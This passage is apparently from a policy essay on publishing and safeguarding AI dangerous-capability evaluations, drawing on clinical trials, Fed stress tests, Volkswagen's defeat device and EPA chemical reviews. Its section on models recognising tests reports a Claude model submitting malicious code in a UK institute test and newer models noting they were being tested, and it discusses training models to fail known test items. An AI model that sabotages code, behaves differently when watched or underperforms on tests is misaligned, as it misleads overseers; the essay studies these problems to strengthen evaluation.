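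A duty to declare a testing plan would let each developer choose its own tests and change them later, as long as it said so. Goldacre and colleagues counted an openly declared change as correct reporting, since researchers often have good reasons to change course. Developers might object that the science is too young for such a duty and that fixed plans would lock in poor methods. That is a good argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, which quickly become outdated as models improve, but it applies less to plans that developers can revise.

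Thresholds can be flexible too. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) recommend that developers publish in advance which results would suggest a substantial rise in risk, without binding themselves to that threshold. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" of this kind internally, so it would only have to publish them.

Some plans will contain details that could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass the tests. For these plans, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, mentions publishing a hash, a short code computed from the document. If the developer later shows the plan to a regulator, the regulator can recompute the hash to confirm that the plan has not changed since the hash was published.

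### The results

Medical researchers often fail to report results even when the law requires it. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results in the public database, although their deadlines had passed. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not say which years it had examined. The figure therefore cannot show whether compliance is getting better or worse.

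Those who do report are often late. Robert Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit for studies linked to the new drugs the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay. But by spring 2026 the FDA had never imposed one. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices of noncompliance. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial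 data*).

Even so, the duty seems to make a difference. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that had reached their completion date, all of one class of diabetes drugs. Researchers had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered, but for only 177 of the other 687. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as who paid for the trials, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

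Regulators could enforce a similar duty on AI developers more easily because only a few companies release frontier models. Anyone can see whether a new model came with a report, though it is harder to tell whether the report is any good.

#### What a good report looks like

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria for written and computer-based tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. The criteria cover, for example, who the model might help, how many questions the test had, which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how human experts did on the same test. The team consulted 23 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

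Reed and colleagues then used STREAM to assess three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what results would have led to a different conclusion.

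These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The format of a test also matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories when asked to choose a single correct answer, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked the models to choose every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have missed a real improvement in a worrying skill. This is not evidence of cherry-picking, because OpenAI stated which format it used and SecureBio published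 its recommended method only afterwards.

These reports are now about 18 months old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Their count is a better guide to what developers tend to leave out than to the quality of the latest system cards.

#### Four objections to publishing results

Companies could meet a reporting duty with vague text. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking narrow questions. They ask whether the report gives the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed. A regulator could write similarly specific rules. CDT warns that a summary such as "low" or "medium" risk is of limited value by itself, and wants enough scientific detail for independent experts to criticise and repeat the tests.

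Publishing should take little extra work, because a developer has already run the tests by the time it writes its report. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences. Some of the missing information, such as the number of questions in a published test, is in the paper that introduced the test.

False reassurance is a more serious problem, because a detailed report can make a poor test look convincing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by disclosing figures that do little to improve safety. STREAM would not prevent this because, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a report can meet the standard even if its tests and conclusions have serious flaws, as long as it gives reviewers enough information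 to find them. Most people will read only the conclusion. Regulators can help by making developers state next to each conclusion what the test could not show, and by never treating a complete report as proof that a model is safe.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a disclosure duty may also deter some developers from testing rigorously, since an alarming result could hurt their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. It suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting, and removing their names from some of the information they share with competitors and outside experts.

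Removing names would not help with a system card, because everyone knows which company's model it describes. Legal protection might help if it covered the act of reporting but not any harm the model later caused. But the simplest answer is to require developers to report a result for each risk on the regulator's minimum list or write "we did not test for this", which would look worse than many bad results. The deterrent would remain for risks outside the list, so developers could be allowed to report exploratory research on those in less detail, unless it influenced the decision to release the model.

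#### Tests that nobody reports and updates that nobody notices

Developers should also have to account for tests on earlier versions of a model. A company might find a dangerous ability in an early version, retrain the model, and report only the better result. Even if the retraining worked, readers would want to know that the problem had existed. *Evaluation Cards* includes a question about whether the developer ran an evaluation on previous versions and did not report it.

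Small updates after release are another gap, because developers mostly publish system cards with major releases. CDT points out that a series of minor updates can add up to a considerable change in a model's abilities and risks, and suggests reports at regular intervals as well as with major releases. But a single update can also change a model considerably, as when one made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. That version lasted only days, so a quarterly report would have come too late to catch it. Developers should therefore also publish short results from their standard release tests with any update that could noticeably change a model's behaviour.

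### Changes to the framework

Developers rewrite the frameworks behind their tests, usually without listing everything they changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. For eight of these revisions, the company had published some account of what was new, such as a blog post or a list of changes. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each important change.

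The eight revisions contained 392 important changes. In their accounts of the revisions, the companies gave no hint of 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the general subject but did not say what had changed or whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this change in its 12-item list of changes.

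A long explanation can still leave out important changes. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but Zhu found that its account of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of 86 important changes. One of the 58 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

These percentages depend on Zhu's judgement about how to classify each change. Anthropic's Claude models helped, but Zhu made the final decisions, and no other person checked them independently. The percentages also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document, the share that companies had not clearly identified fell from 64% to 49%. In seven of the eight revisions, Zhu found that companies were quieter about changes that weakened a commitment.

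California's law probably won't fix this, because it requires companies to justify their changes but not to list them. A company can explain why it took a new approach without mentioning many of the changes it made. In Zhu's data, companies were no more open about the revisions they made after the law took effect, though eight revisions are too few to judge its effect.

Zhu proposes that developers list every important change and its direction. Developers could also publish a redline, a copy of the document with all additions and deletions marked. Anthropic already does this for most revisions, but did not for the February 2026 rewrite. A redline takes almost no effort to make and shows every change, but it marks a spelling correction as prominently as a weaker threshold. Developers should therefore publish both the list and the redline.

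### What a useful disclosure contains

STREAM covers most of what a reader needs to know about a test, but not how the developer chose which risks to test for or how its framework has changed. A fuller disclosure would have six parts, illustrated here with the invented trial of 40 novices.

1. Risks included and excluded, published before testing. The developer lists the risks it will test for and the serious ones it considered and left out, with a reason for each.
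2. Test design, published before testing. This covers who might misuse the model, what the developer will compare it with, how many people or questions it will use, how it will score them, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. It includes an example question, with dangerous details removed. Here, readers would learn that the trial has 20 people per group and would probably miss a doubling of the success rate.
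3. Effort spent, planned before testing and confirmed with the results. The developer states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, what tools and computing budget the model had, and how long staff spent trying to draw out its abilities. In the trial, it would also say how much time and training the novices had.
4. Threshold, published before testing. The developer gives the result that would worry it, what it would do in response, and how it would treat an unclear result. For instance, it might say that it will delay the release if the ratio of success rates is 1.5 or more, even if the difference is not statistically significant.
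5. Result, published by the time of release. The developer reports every planned test, including any it abandoned, and labels any it added later. It gives the uncertainty, any important disagreement among its staff about what the result means, and its conclusion. The ratio of 1.6 would appear with its interval of about 0.6 to 4.
6. Change log, updated whenever something changes. The developer records every departure from the plan and every important change to its framework, with the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. If it raised the threshold from 1.5 to 2 after seeing the ratio of 1.6, the log would show both the change and the date.

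## What should stay confidential

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything about a test. Full details could help an attacker, give a rival the benefit of expensive research, or spoil the test for the next model. Publishing the test items (the actual questions, tasks and answer keys) often does this kind of harm, publishing the method does so less often, and publishing the name of a risk or its threshold rarely does.

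### Details that help attackers

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spread. Tests for dangerous capabilities contain a lot of it. To check whether a model gives correct advice about biological weapons, testers need to know the correct advice, so their answer key might be more useful to an attacker than the model is. Results for each step of a task are also sensitive because they show where the model helps most.

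Naming a risk doesn't help an attacker, since biological weapons, for example, are already named in Californian law, the EU's code and most developers' frameworks. Knowing the threshold for delaying a release, such as novices succeeding 1.5 times as often with the model as without it, doesn't help anyone grow a virus. Most of the method is also harmless to publish, including the number of participants, their training and what they were compared with. But a full laboratory protocol could help an attacker by revealing which steps experts think would stop a beginner.

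Chemists have already made a similar distinction. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had used an AI model designed to find safe drugs to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers described the danger and their general approach but did not publish the list of molecules, which policymakers did not need to act on the warning.

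Naming a risk could occasionally be dangerous. A developer might discover a route to a weapon that nobody had thought of, and even a short description could give others a hint. The developer could then publish the broad category and tell only the regulator about the route. This should be a rare exception, because naming a risk such as manipulation is unlikely to endanger anyone.

Keeping the items secret also has a drawback, because a biologist who cannot see the questions cannot point out that they are too easy. Some outsiders therefore need to see them. Sixteen companies accepted this principle at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Belfield (2025) recounts in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that they promised public transparency about their safety commitments unless it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate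 to the societal benefit". They also said that they should still share details they could not make public with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

Belfield applies this to the security of data centres. A company could say publicly whether it thinks its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government exactly which measures it has taken. A developer could treat a biology test in much the same way.

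### Trade secrets

Companies also have a reasonable commercial objection to disclosing their test methods. The prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance in a dangerous-capability test can also make it a better product. A developer that spent months working these out would be giving them to its competitors. The developers that test most thoroughly would have the most to give away, so a badly written disclosure duty could discourage good testing.

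Publishing test plans before a release could also help rivals. Belfield notes that companies may not want rivals to know when they will finish training a model, how much computing power it will use or how capable they expect it to be, because rivals could work out costs and change their own release dates. A test plan for a named model would at least reveal that the model is coming.

These are good reasons to protect prompts, software tools and release dates, but poor reasons to hide the threshold, the number of participants or the list of risks, which would tell a competitor very little about how to build a better model. A developer could also avoid the timing problem fairly easily by publishing a standing plan for whatever frontier model it releases next, without giving the model's name or date, and updating the plan when its methods change.

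Companies may also call something a trade secret for other reasons. Belfield gives the example of training data, which developers often describe as commercially sensitive. Good data does give a company an advantage, but critics allege that disclosure could also reveal that the company had copied copyrighted work, giving others evidence for lawsuits. A reader cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph why the company withheld it.

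Commercial secrets in AI also lose their value quickly. A technique for getting better answers from a model released in 2025 is unlikely to be worth much to a rival in 2027. Redactions for commercial reasons could expire after a year unless the developer shows that the information still has commercial value. Redactions that keep dangerous biology from attackers should not expire, because that information will remain dangerous.

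Some safety knowledge ought to reach competitors sooner. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about risks and safeguards with each other, with independent experts and with government, but give details of how they build their models only to government. A developer would receive its rivals' information only if it contributed its own. They admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Belfield thinks that publishing commercial information or giving it to a government should not raise concerns under competition law, but that private exchanges between selected competitors might. Exchanging the information through a government or another third party would be safer.

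### Training a model to pass

A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model to do badly on them while the model stays just as dangerous on others. But a developer that writes its own test already knows the questions, so this objection to publishing them matters most for tests that a regulator or outside evaluator sets. Banking regulators have argued about the objection for years, and the US Federal Reserve changed its policy in 2026.

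#### How the Fed tests banks

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress told the Federal Reserve to check every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe downturn. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how these "stress tests" work. The Fed invents a recession by first deciding how far unemployment rises, then choosing figures for the rest of the economy to match. It puts the recession and each bank's data into 21 models, which estimate the bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. Capital is roughly how much a bank can lose before it can't pay what it owes. The Fed assumes that each bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending.

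Since 2020, the result has helped to set how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed takes the fall from the bank's starting capital ratio to its lowest projected ratio and adds a year of planned dividends. Suppose a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9.2% in the imaginary recession, and plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are):

(12 − 9.2) + 0.5 = 3.3

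The bank needs a buffer of 3.3% on top of its minimum requirement. If it has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is $16.5 billion, and a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the Fed's estimate changes the buffer by $500 million. Banks therefore care a great deal about the details of the models.

The Fed used to publish only some of these details. It told banks the scenario by 15 February each year, and from 2019 it published more about the models, such as their main variables and average loss rates. It did not publish the full equations, because it feared that banks would use them to improve their results without reducing their risks.

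For example, suppose a Fed model projects that a recession would wipe out 4% of the value of loans to shops and 3% of loans to hotels. A bank's own records suggest that the figure for shops is right but the figure for hotels should be 5%. If the bank moves $20 billion from shops to hotels, its projected losses fall by $200 million, but its likely losses in a real recession rise by $200 million. Other banks might spot the same error and do the same, and then a bad year for hotels would hurt them all at once.

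#### The lawsuit and the proposal

On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose publishing its stress-test models and taking comments on its scenarios. The next day, five business groups sued it, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) reports that the groups wanted the Fed to open the design of the tests to public comment and did not ask the court to abolish them. According to Banking Dive, the groups said in their complaint that models "adopted in secret" produced "vacillating and unexplained" capital requirements.

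A bank that must set aside billions of dollars can reasonably expect to know why, and it cannot easily challenge a mistake in an equation it has never seen. An AI company would have a similar complaint if a regulator blocked its model because of a secret test.

In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing the models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with their known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It would take comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models, and would answer substantive comments before making a change. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was pleased with the proposal but disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to get the board to act.

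The Fed argued that outside comments would improve the models, and that banks could plan better if they could predict their requirements. It acknowledged that disclosure would also make gaming easier, and proposed two changes to the timetable to make it harder. First, it would test each bank's balance sheet from 30 September instead of 31 December, and publish the scenario for comment only after that date, when it would be too late for a bank to rearrange its loans to suit it. The drawback is that the balance sheets would be three months older. Second, the Fed also tests some banks with large trading businesses against a sudden hypothetical market crash, using their positions on a particular date. It would choose that date from a full year instead of five months, so that banks could not prepare by adjusting their positions for a short period.

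#### The case against publishing

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, cast the only vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the Fed's models underestimated, and would temporarily adjust their books to look safer. He also expected them to spend less on assessing risks themselves. If every bank relied on the Fed's models, a mistake in them would be much harder to notice.

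Barr also expected that in a consultation, banks would object whenever a model made them hold too much capital and keep quiet when it made them hold too little, so the requirements would gradually fall. He thought annual reviews would make the models slow to change, and that the Fed could not make its models secret again if publishing them went badly.

According to Barr, the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital in the Fed's 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last. He also criticised the Fed for acknowledging that gaming would increase but not estimating by how much. This criticism seems fair, because gaming was the proposal's main drawback.

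Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in July 2025 to giving banks more certainty about their requirements, saying, "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, responding to Barr's alternative plan in the same Banking Dive report, said that keeping more of the process secret would be poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

#### What happened in 2026

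The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the year's scenarios in February and said they were substantially similar to those it had proposed. According to a staff memo, the changes included smaller shocks to the prices of some securities and commodities. Barr had predicted changes in this direction, but this is only one example, and the Fed may have had good technical reasons.

The Fed also froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models revised in light of the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again, arguing that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate. The delay was a real drawback of consultation, though perhaps mostly a one-off result of opening up so many models at once.

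In June, the banks' total capital fell less in the imaginary recession than in any test since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). This does not show that disclosure weakened the test, because the banks may have been in better shape and Barr had already said that the proposed recession was mild compared with earlier tests.

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will take comments on its scenarios and models every year, and will average each bank's results over two years. Public comments led to two new provisions, which Bowman described twelve days before the vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*).

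According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This should make the test harder to game, because a bank that protects itself against one crash may be exposed to the other.

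Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using stress tests to set capital requirements because they have become increasingly hollow. He would keep them as a flexible way for supervisors to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Something similar could work for AI. A regulator could use published methods for the tests that decide whether a developer has crossed a threshold, and let its staff look for other dangers without announcing how.

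It is too early to tell who was right about gaming, but the banks wanted the models enough to go to court for them. People who have to pass a test benefit from knowing exactly how it works, and an AI regulator should remember this if developers ask for its test questions in advance.

### What Volkswagen got away with

Car makers knew even more about their tests than banks did. American regulators published the laboratory test for exhaust emissions in such detail that manufacturers could look up the car's speed at every second. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

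Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had paid them to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth to American regulators in September 2015, after they threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

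Publishing the legal limit did no harm, and the researchers needed the limit to tell that the cars were exceeding it. The test's weakness was that it was the same every time, so a car could be programmed to detect it.

Regulators made the tests less predictable in response. Within days of the scandal becoming public, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would also test cars in other conditions drivers might reasonably meet, without saying exactly which. The EU added a test on public roads, compulsory for new types of car from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Its rules are public, including how long a trip should last and how much of it should be in towns. But traffic, weather and hills differ on every trip, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for one particular drive.

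The EU's test at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly to account for errors in the portable equipment. The EU later reduced this to 1.43 times. Even with this leeway, roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules.

#### Hidden questions for AI

An AI regulator could publish the rules of a test and keep some of the questions secret. For example, it could say that the test has 100 questions about laboratory work, explain who wrote them and how it scores the answers, and publish only 50 of the questions. If a developer had trained its model to fail the published questions, the model's answers to the hidden ones would probably reveal it.

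Suppose a model answers 20% of the published questions correctly and 60% of the hidden ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.09

The gap of 40 percentage points is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. With so few questions, a gap of 10 points could easily be. The regulator would need several hundred questions in each set to detect a 10-point gap reliably. It would also have to keep writing new ones, because a developer that runs the test itself will see the hidden questions.

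The regulator could also borrow the Fed's idea of fixing the date first. A developer would submit the version of the model it planned to release before the regulator chose the questions. Any later change to the model would require new questions. This would prevent a developer from training the model on the exact questions, though it could still train it on the general subject of the test.

### Models that recognise a test

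Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise the test, but AI models can sometimes recognise a test without anyone intending it. Models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include tests that somebody has posted online. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with ordinary users, so its developer could get a misleading result even if everyone at the company was honest.

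Recent models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are better behaved or attacked less because they thought they were being tested.

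The test items and the exact set-up are the details that matter here. A model gains little from training on documents that reveal that its developer tests for cyberattacks or that the threshold is 10%. Developers should therefore keep the items they plan to reuse off the internet and out of their training data.

But secrecy will only partly solve this problem. A model may guess that it is being tested because the situation looks artificial, even if nobody has published the test. Developers also need to make their tests more realistic and check the results against how the model behaves in real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with cars. Developers should publish how often the model appeared to recognise a test, since readers need this to judge a reassuring result.

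### Three levels of access

These objections justify three levels of access. The public should see anything that helps it judge whether a test was suitable and understand its result. The regulator and outside expert reviewers it has approved should also see hazardous details and genuine trade secrets. Nobody outside the test team, including the developer's staff who train models, should routinely have access to test items that the team plans to reuse.

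Suppose the hypothetical trial of 40 novices involved a laboratory task that someone would have to master to make a biological weapon.

| Part of the evaluation | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The risk: novices getting help with a biological weapon | Public | It is already in laws and frameworks |
| Participants' training, group sizes, baseline and scoring method | Public | A statistician can object that 20 people per group are too few |
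| The threshold of 1.5, and the delay that follows | Public | It is no use to an attacker |
| The laboratory steps in the task | Public in outline; regulator and reviewers in full | The full list could show an attacker where beginners get stuck |
| Time and computing budget spent on drawing out the model's abilities | Public | Readers can judge whether the developer tried hard enough |
| The prompts and software tools used for this | Regulator and reviewers, then the public after a year if they are safe to publish | They may be trade secrets, but not for long |
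| The instructions and marking key used in this trial | Regulator and reviewers | A reviewer has to check that the experts marked correctly |
| Tasks saved for the next model | Test team only | Publishing them would spoil them |
| The overall ratio of 1.6, with its interval | Public | It is the main result |
| Results for each laboratory step | Regulator and reviewers | They show where the model helps most |
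| The novices' plans and their conversations with the model | Regulator and reviewers, with the novices' names removed | They may contain dangerous instructions |
| Safeguards that failed during the trial | Regulator and reviewers; the public in general terms after a fix | Attackers could use them in the meantime |
| A description of everything withheld, with reasons | Public | Readers can see what kind of evidence is missing |

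The strictest level needs one exception, to let reviewers inspect a random sample of the saved tasks at the developer's offices without taking copies. Otherwise, a developer could fill its test with easy or irrelevant tasks. After using a task for the last time, the test team can send it to the regulator.

A regulator also has to be able to keep secrets. Kolt and colleagues say a government body receiving this information needs good information security, technical expertise, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. Few governments have all of these today. A regulator that stored every developer's answer keys on an insecure server could create a worse hazard than the one it was trying to prevent. For the most dangerous material, it would be better for officials to read the documents where they are held than to collect copies.

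These arrangements have to exist before anyone needs them. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details, and officials hoped to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them. But experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. After seeing revised versions, the board supported publication, and both papers appeared in full that year. There were also scientific reasons to publish, but without a working system for limited access, the practical choice was to publish the details in full or withhold them from almost everyone.

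### Who checks what developers redact

Developers will sometimes remove too much from the public version of a report, out of caution or embarrassment. California lets them decide what to remove, while the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials challenge redactions to outside assessors' reports. METR's recent report on Anthropic shows why someone independent should check the redactions.

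METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The conclusions are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers.

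This is a serious reason, because if the evidence showed how to use AI to speed up AI research, publishing it could spread the capability METR was assessing. A company that wanted to protect a commercial lead would also give this reason. Both motives may have played a part, and readers of the public version can't tell how much each mattered.

The arrangement was still much better than keeping METR out. METR could tell the public that important evidence was missing, and it separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR is in a position to judge whether the redacted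 evidence would have supported a stronger statement, which the public cannot check.

METR had access because Anthropic agreed to provide it. A reviewer in that position may worry that the company will not invite it back if it criticizes the redactions too strongly. The law should therefore give accredited reviewers a right to see the full report and to publish a short statement alongside the redacted version. In the statement, the reviewer would describe the kinds of material the developer removed, and say whether the stated reasons were plausible and whether the public version would lead readers to the same conclusion as the full report. The developer could check the statement for dangerous details but could not change the reviewer's opinion.

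If the reviewer and the developer disagreed, the regulator would decide by a fixed deadline. Officials are more likely to get into trouble for releasing a dangerous detail than for hiding a useful one, so regulators have reason to be cautious too. Researchers and journalists should therefore also be able to ask for a review, and the regulator should publish its reasons as far as it safely can.

The regulator would often have options between publishing a document in full and withholding it entirely. In a case like Anthropic's, it could ask for a chart of the overall rate of progress without the methods behind it, or order the company to publish the commercially sensitive evidence a year later. It could withhold any part that would still help others accelerate AI research dangerously.

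## How chemical and environmental regulators consult on what to test

If a developer has to publish its test plan before testing, outsiders can object while there is still time to change it. Regulators of chemicals and construction projects have invited such objections for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes comments on how it will evaluate a chemical. The EU asks for existing data before a company tests a chemical on animals. American agencies ask the public what to study before they review the environmental effects of a mine or a railway.

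EPA's plans look most like an AI test plan because they set out hazards, routes to harm and methods. But EPA is planning its own evaluation of other people's products. The EU procedure is closer to a developer testing its own model, since the manufacturer proposes the test.

### Chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave EPA no process or timetable for evaluating chemicals. Congress added both in 2016, when EPA already had a large backlog. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, notes that the official inventory contains more than 86,000 chemicals and that nobody has evaluated most of them for serious risks.

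*General Practices and Procedures*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the current procedure. A high-priority rating starts the evaluation.

| Step | What EPA publishes | Time for comments | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chemical | Its name and why EPA chose it | 90 days | None |
| Proposed priority | A proposed rating of high or low, with the evidence | 90 days | None |
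| Final priority | The rating, with the evidence | None | 9 to 12 months after EPA names the chemical |
| Draft scope | What EPA plans to study, and how | At least 45 days | 3 months after the high-priority rating |
| Final scope | The settled plan, with any changes from the draft | None | 6 months after the rating |
| Draft evaluation | EPA's provisional findings | At least 60 days, plus peer review | None |
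| Final evaluation | Whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | None | 3 years after the rating, or 3½ with an extension |

If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it has another two years to issue a final rule restricting the chemical. The whole process can therefore legally take about six and a half years, not counting any extension of the deadline for the rule.

The scope has to cover the chemical's uses, the people and wildlife exposed to it, its hazards, and a model of how each use could lead to harm. It also includes an analysis plan, with EPA's hypotheses, data and methods and how the agency will deal with uncertainty. The uses include any that are "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen", so a manufacturer can't exclude a common misuse from the evaluation just by warning against it on the label.

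Consulting on the scope need not take extra time, because EPA normally expects to publish the draft scope together with the proposed rating, so that people can comment on both at once. If EPA still lacks the information to rate a chemical as low priority after the first round of comments, it must propose a high-priority rating, so a company gains nothing at this stage from a lack of research.

Manufacturers can also ask EPA to evaluate their own chemicals, which is a closer match for an AI developer's situation. The company has to give EPA everything it knows, or could reasonably find out, about the chemical's hazards and who is exposed. EPA publishes the request with confidential information removed and gives the public at least 60 days to point out what is missing. EPA then has 90 days to decide whether the comments have identified missing information. If they have, it can stop work until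 the company provides it.

#### Asbestos that was already in the walls

The first big argument was about what counts as a use. EPA's original 2017 procedure excluded "legacy uses", meaning uses for which nobody makes or sells the chemical any more. Asbestos insulation installed in the 1960s would be a legacy use, even though a builder could still breathe it in.

Fifteen organisations challenged the procedure in court, including environmental groups, an asbestos awareness group and the steelworkers' union. The American Chemistry Council, the US Chamber of Commerce and more than a dozen other industry groups joined the case on EPA's side. In November 2019, the Ninth Circuit ruled partly for the challengers in *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. USEPA*. It held that EPA could exclude waste people had already thrown away, but not legacy uses or the disposal of materials from those uses, such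 as insulation a builder strips out.

Bob Sussman, a lawyer for one of the groups, said in Toxic-Free Future's *Court Issues Decision in Safer Chemicals Healthy Families* that EPA would now have to assess the asbestos in millions of buildings. EPA finished evaluating chrysotile, the kind of asbestos still in commercial use, in December 2020. It finished evaluating legacy uses, including the asbestos in those buildings, in December 2024. It then missed its December 2025 deadline for proposing restrictions. After the asbestos awareness group sued, EPA said it would propose them by June 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

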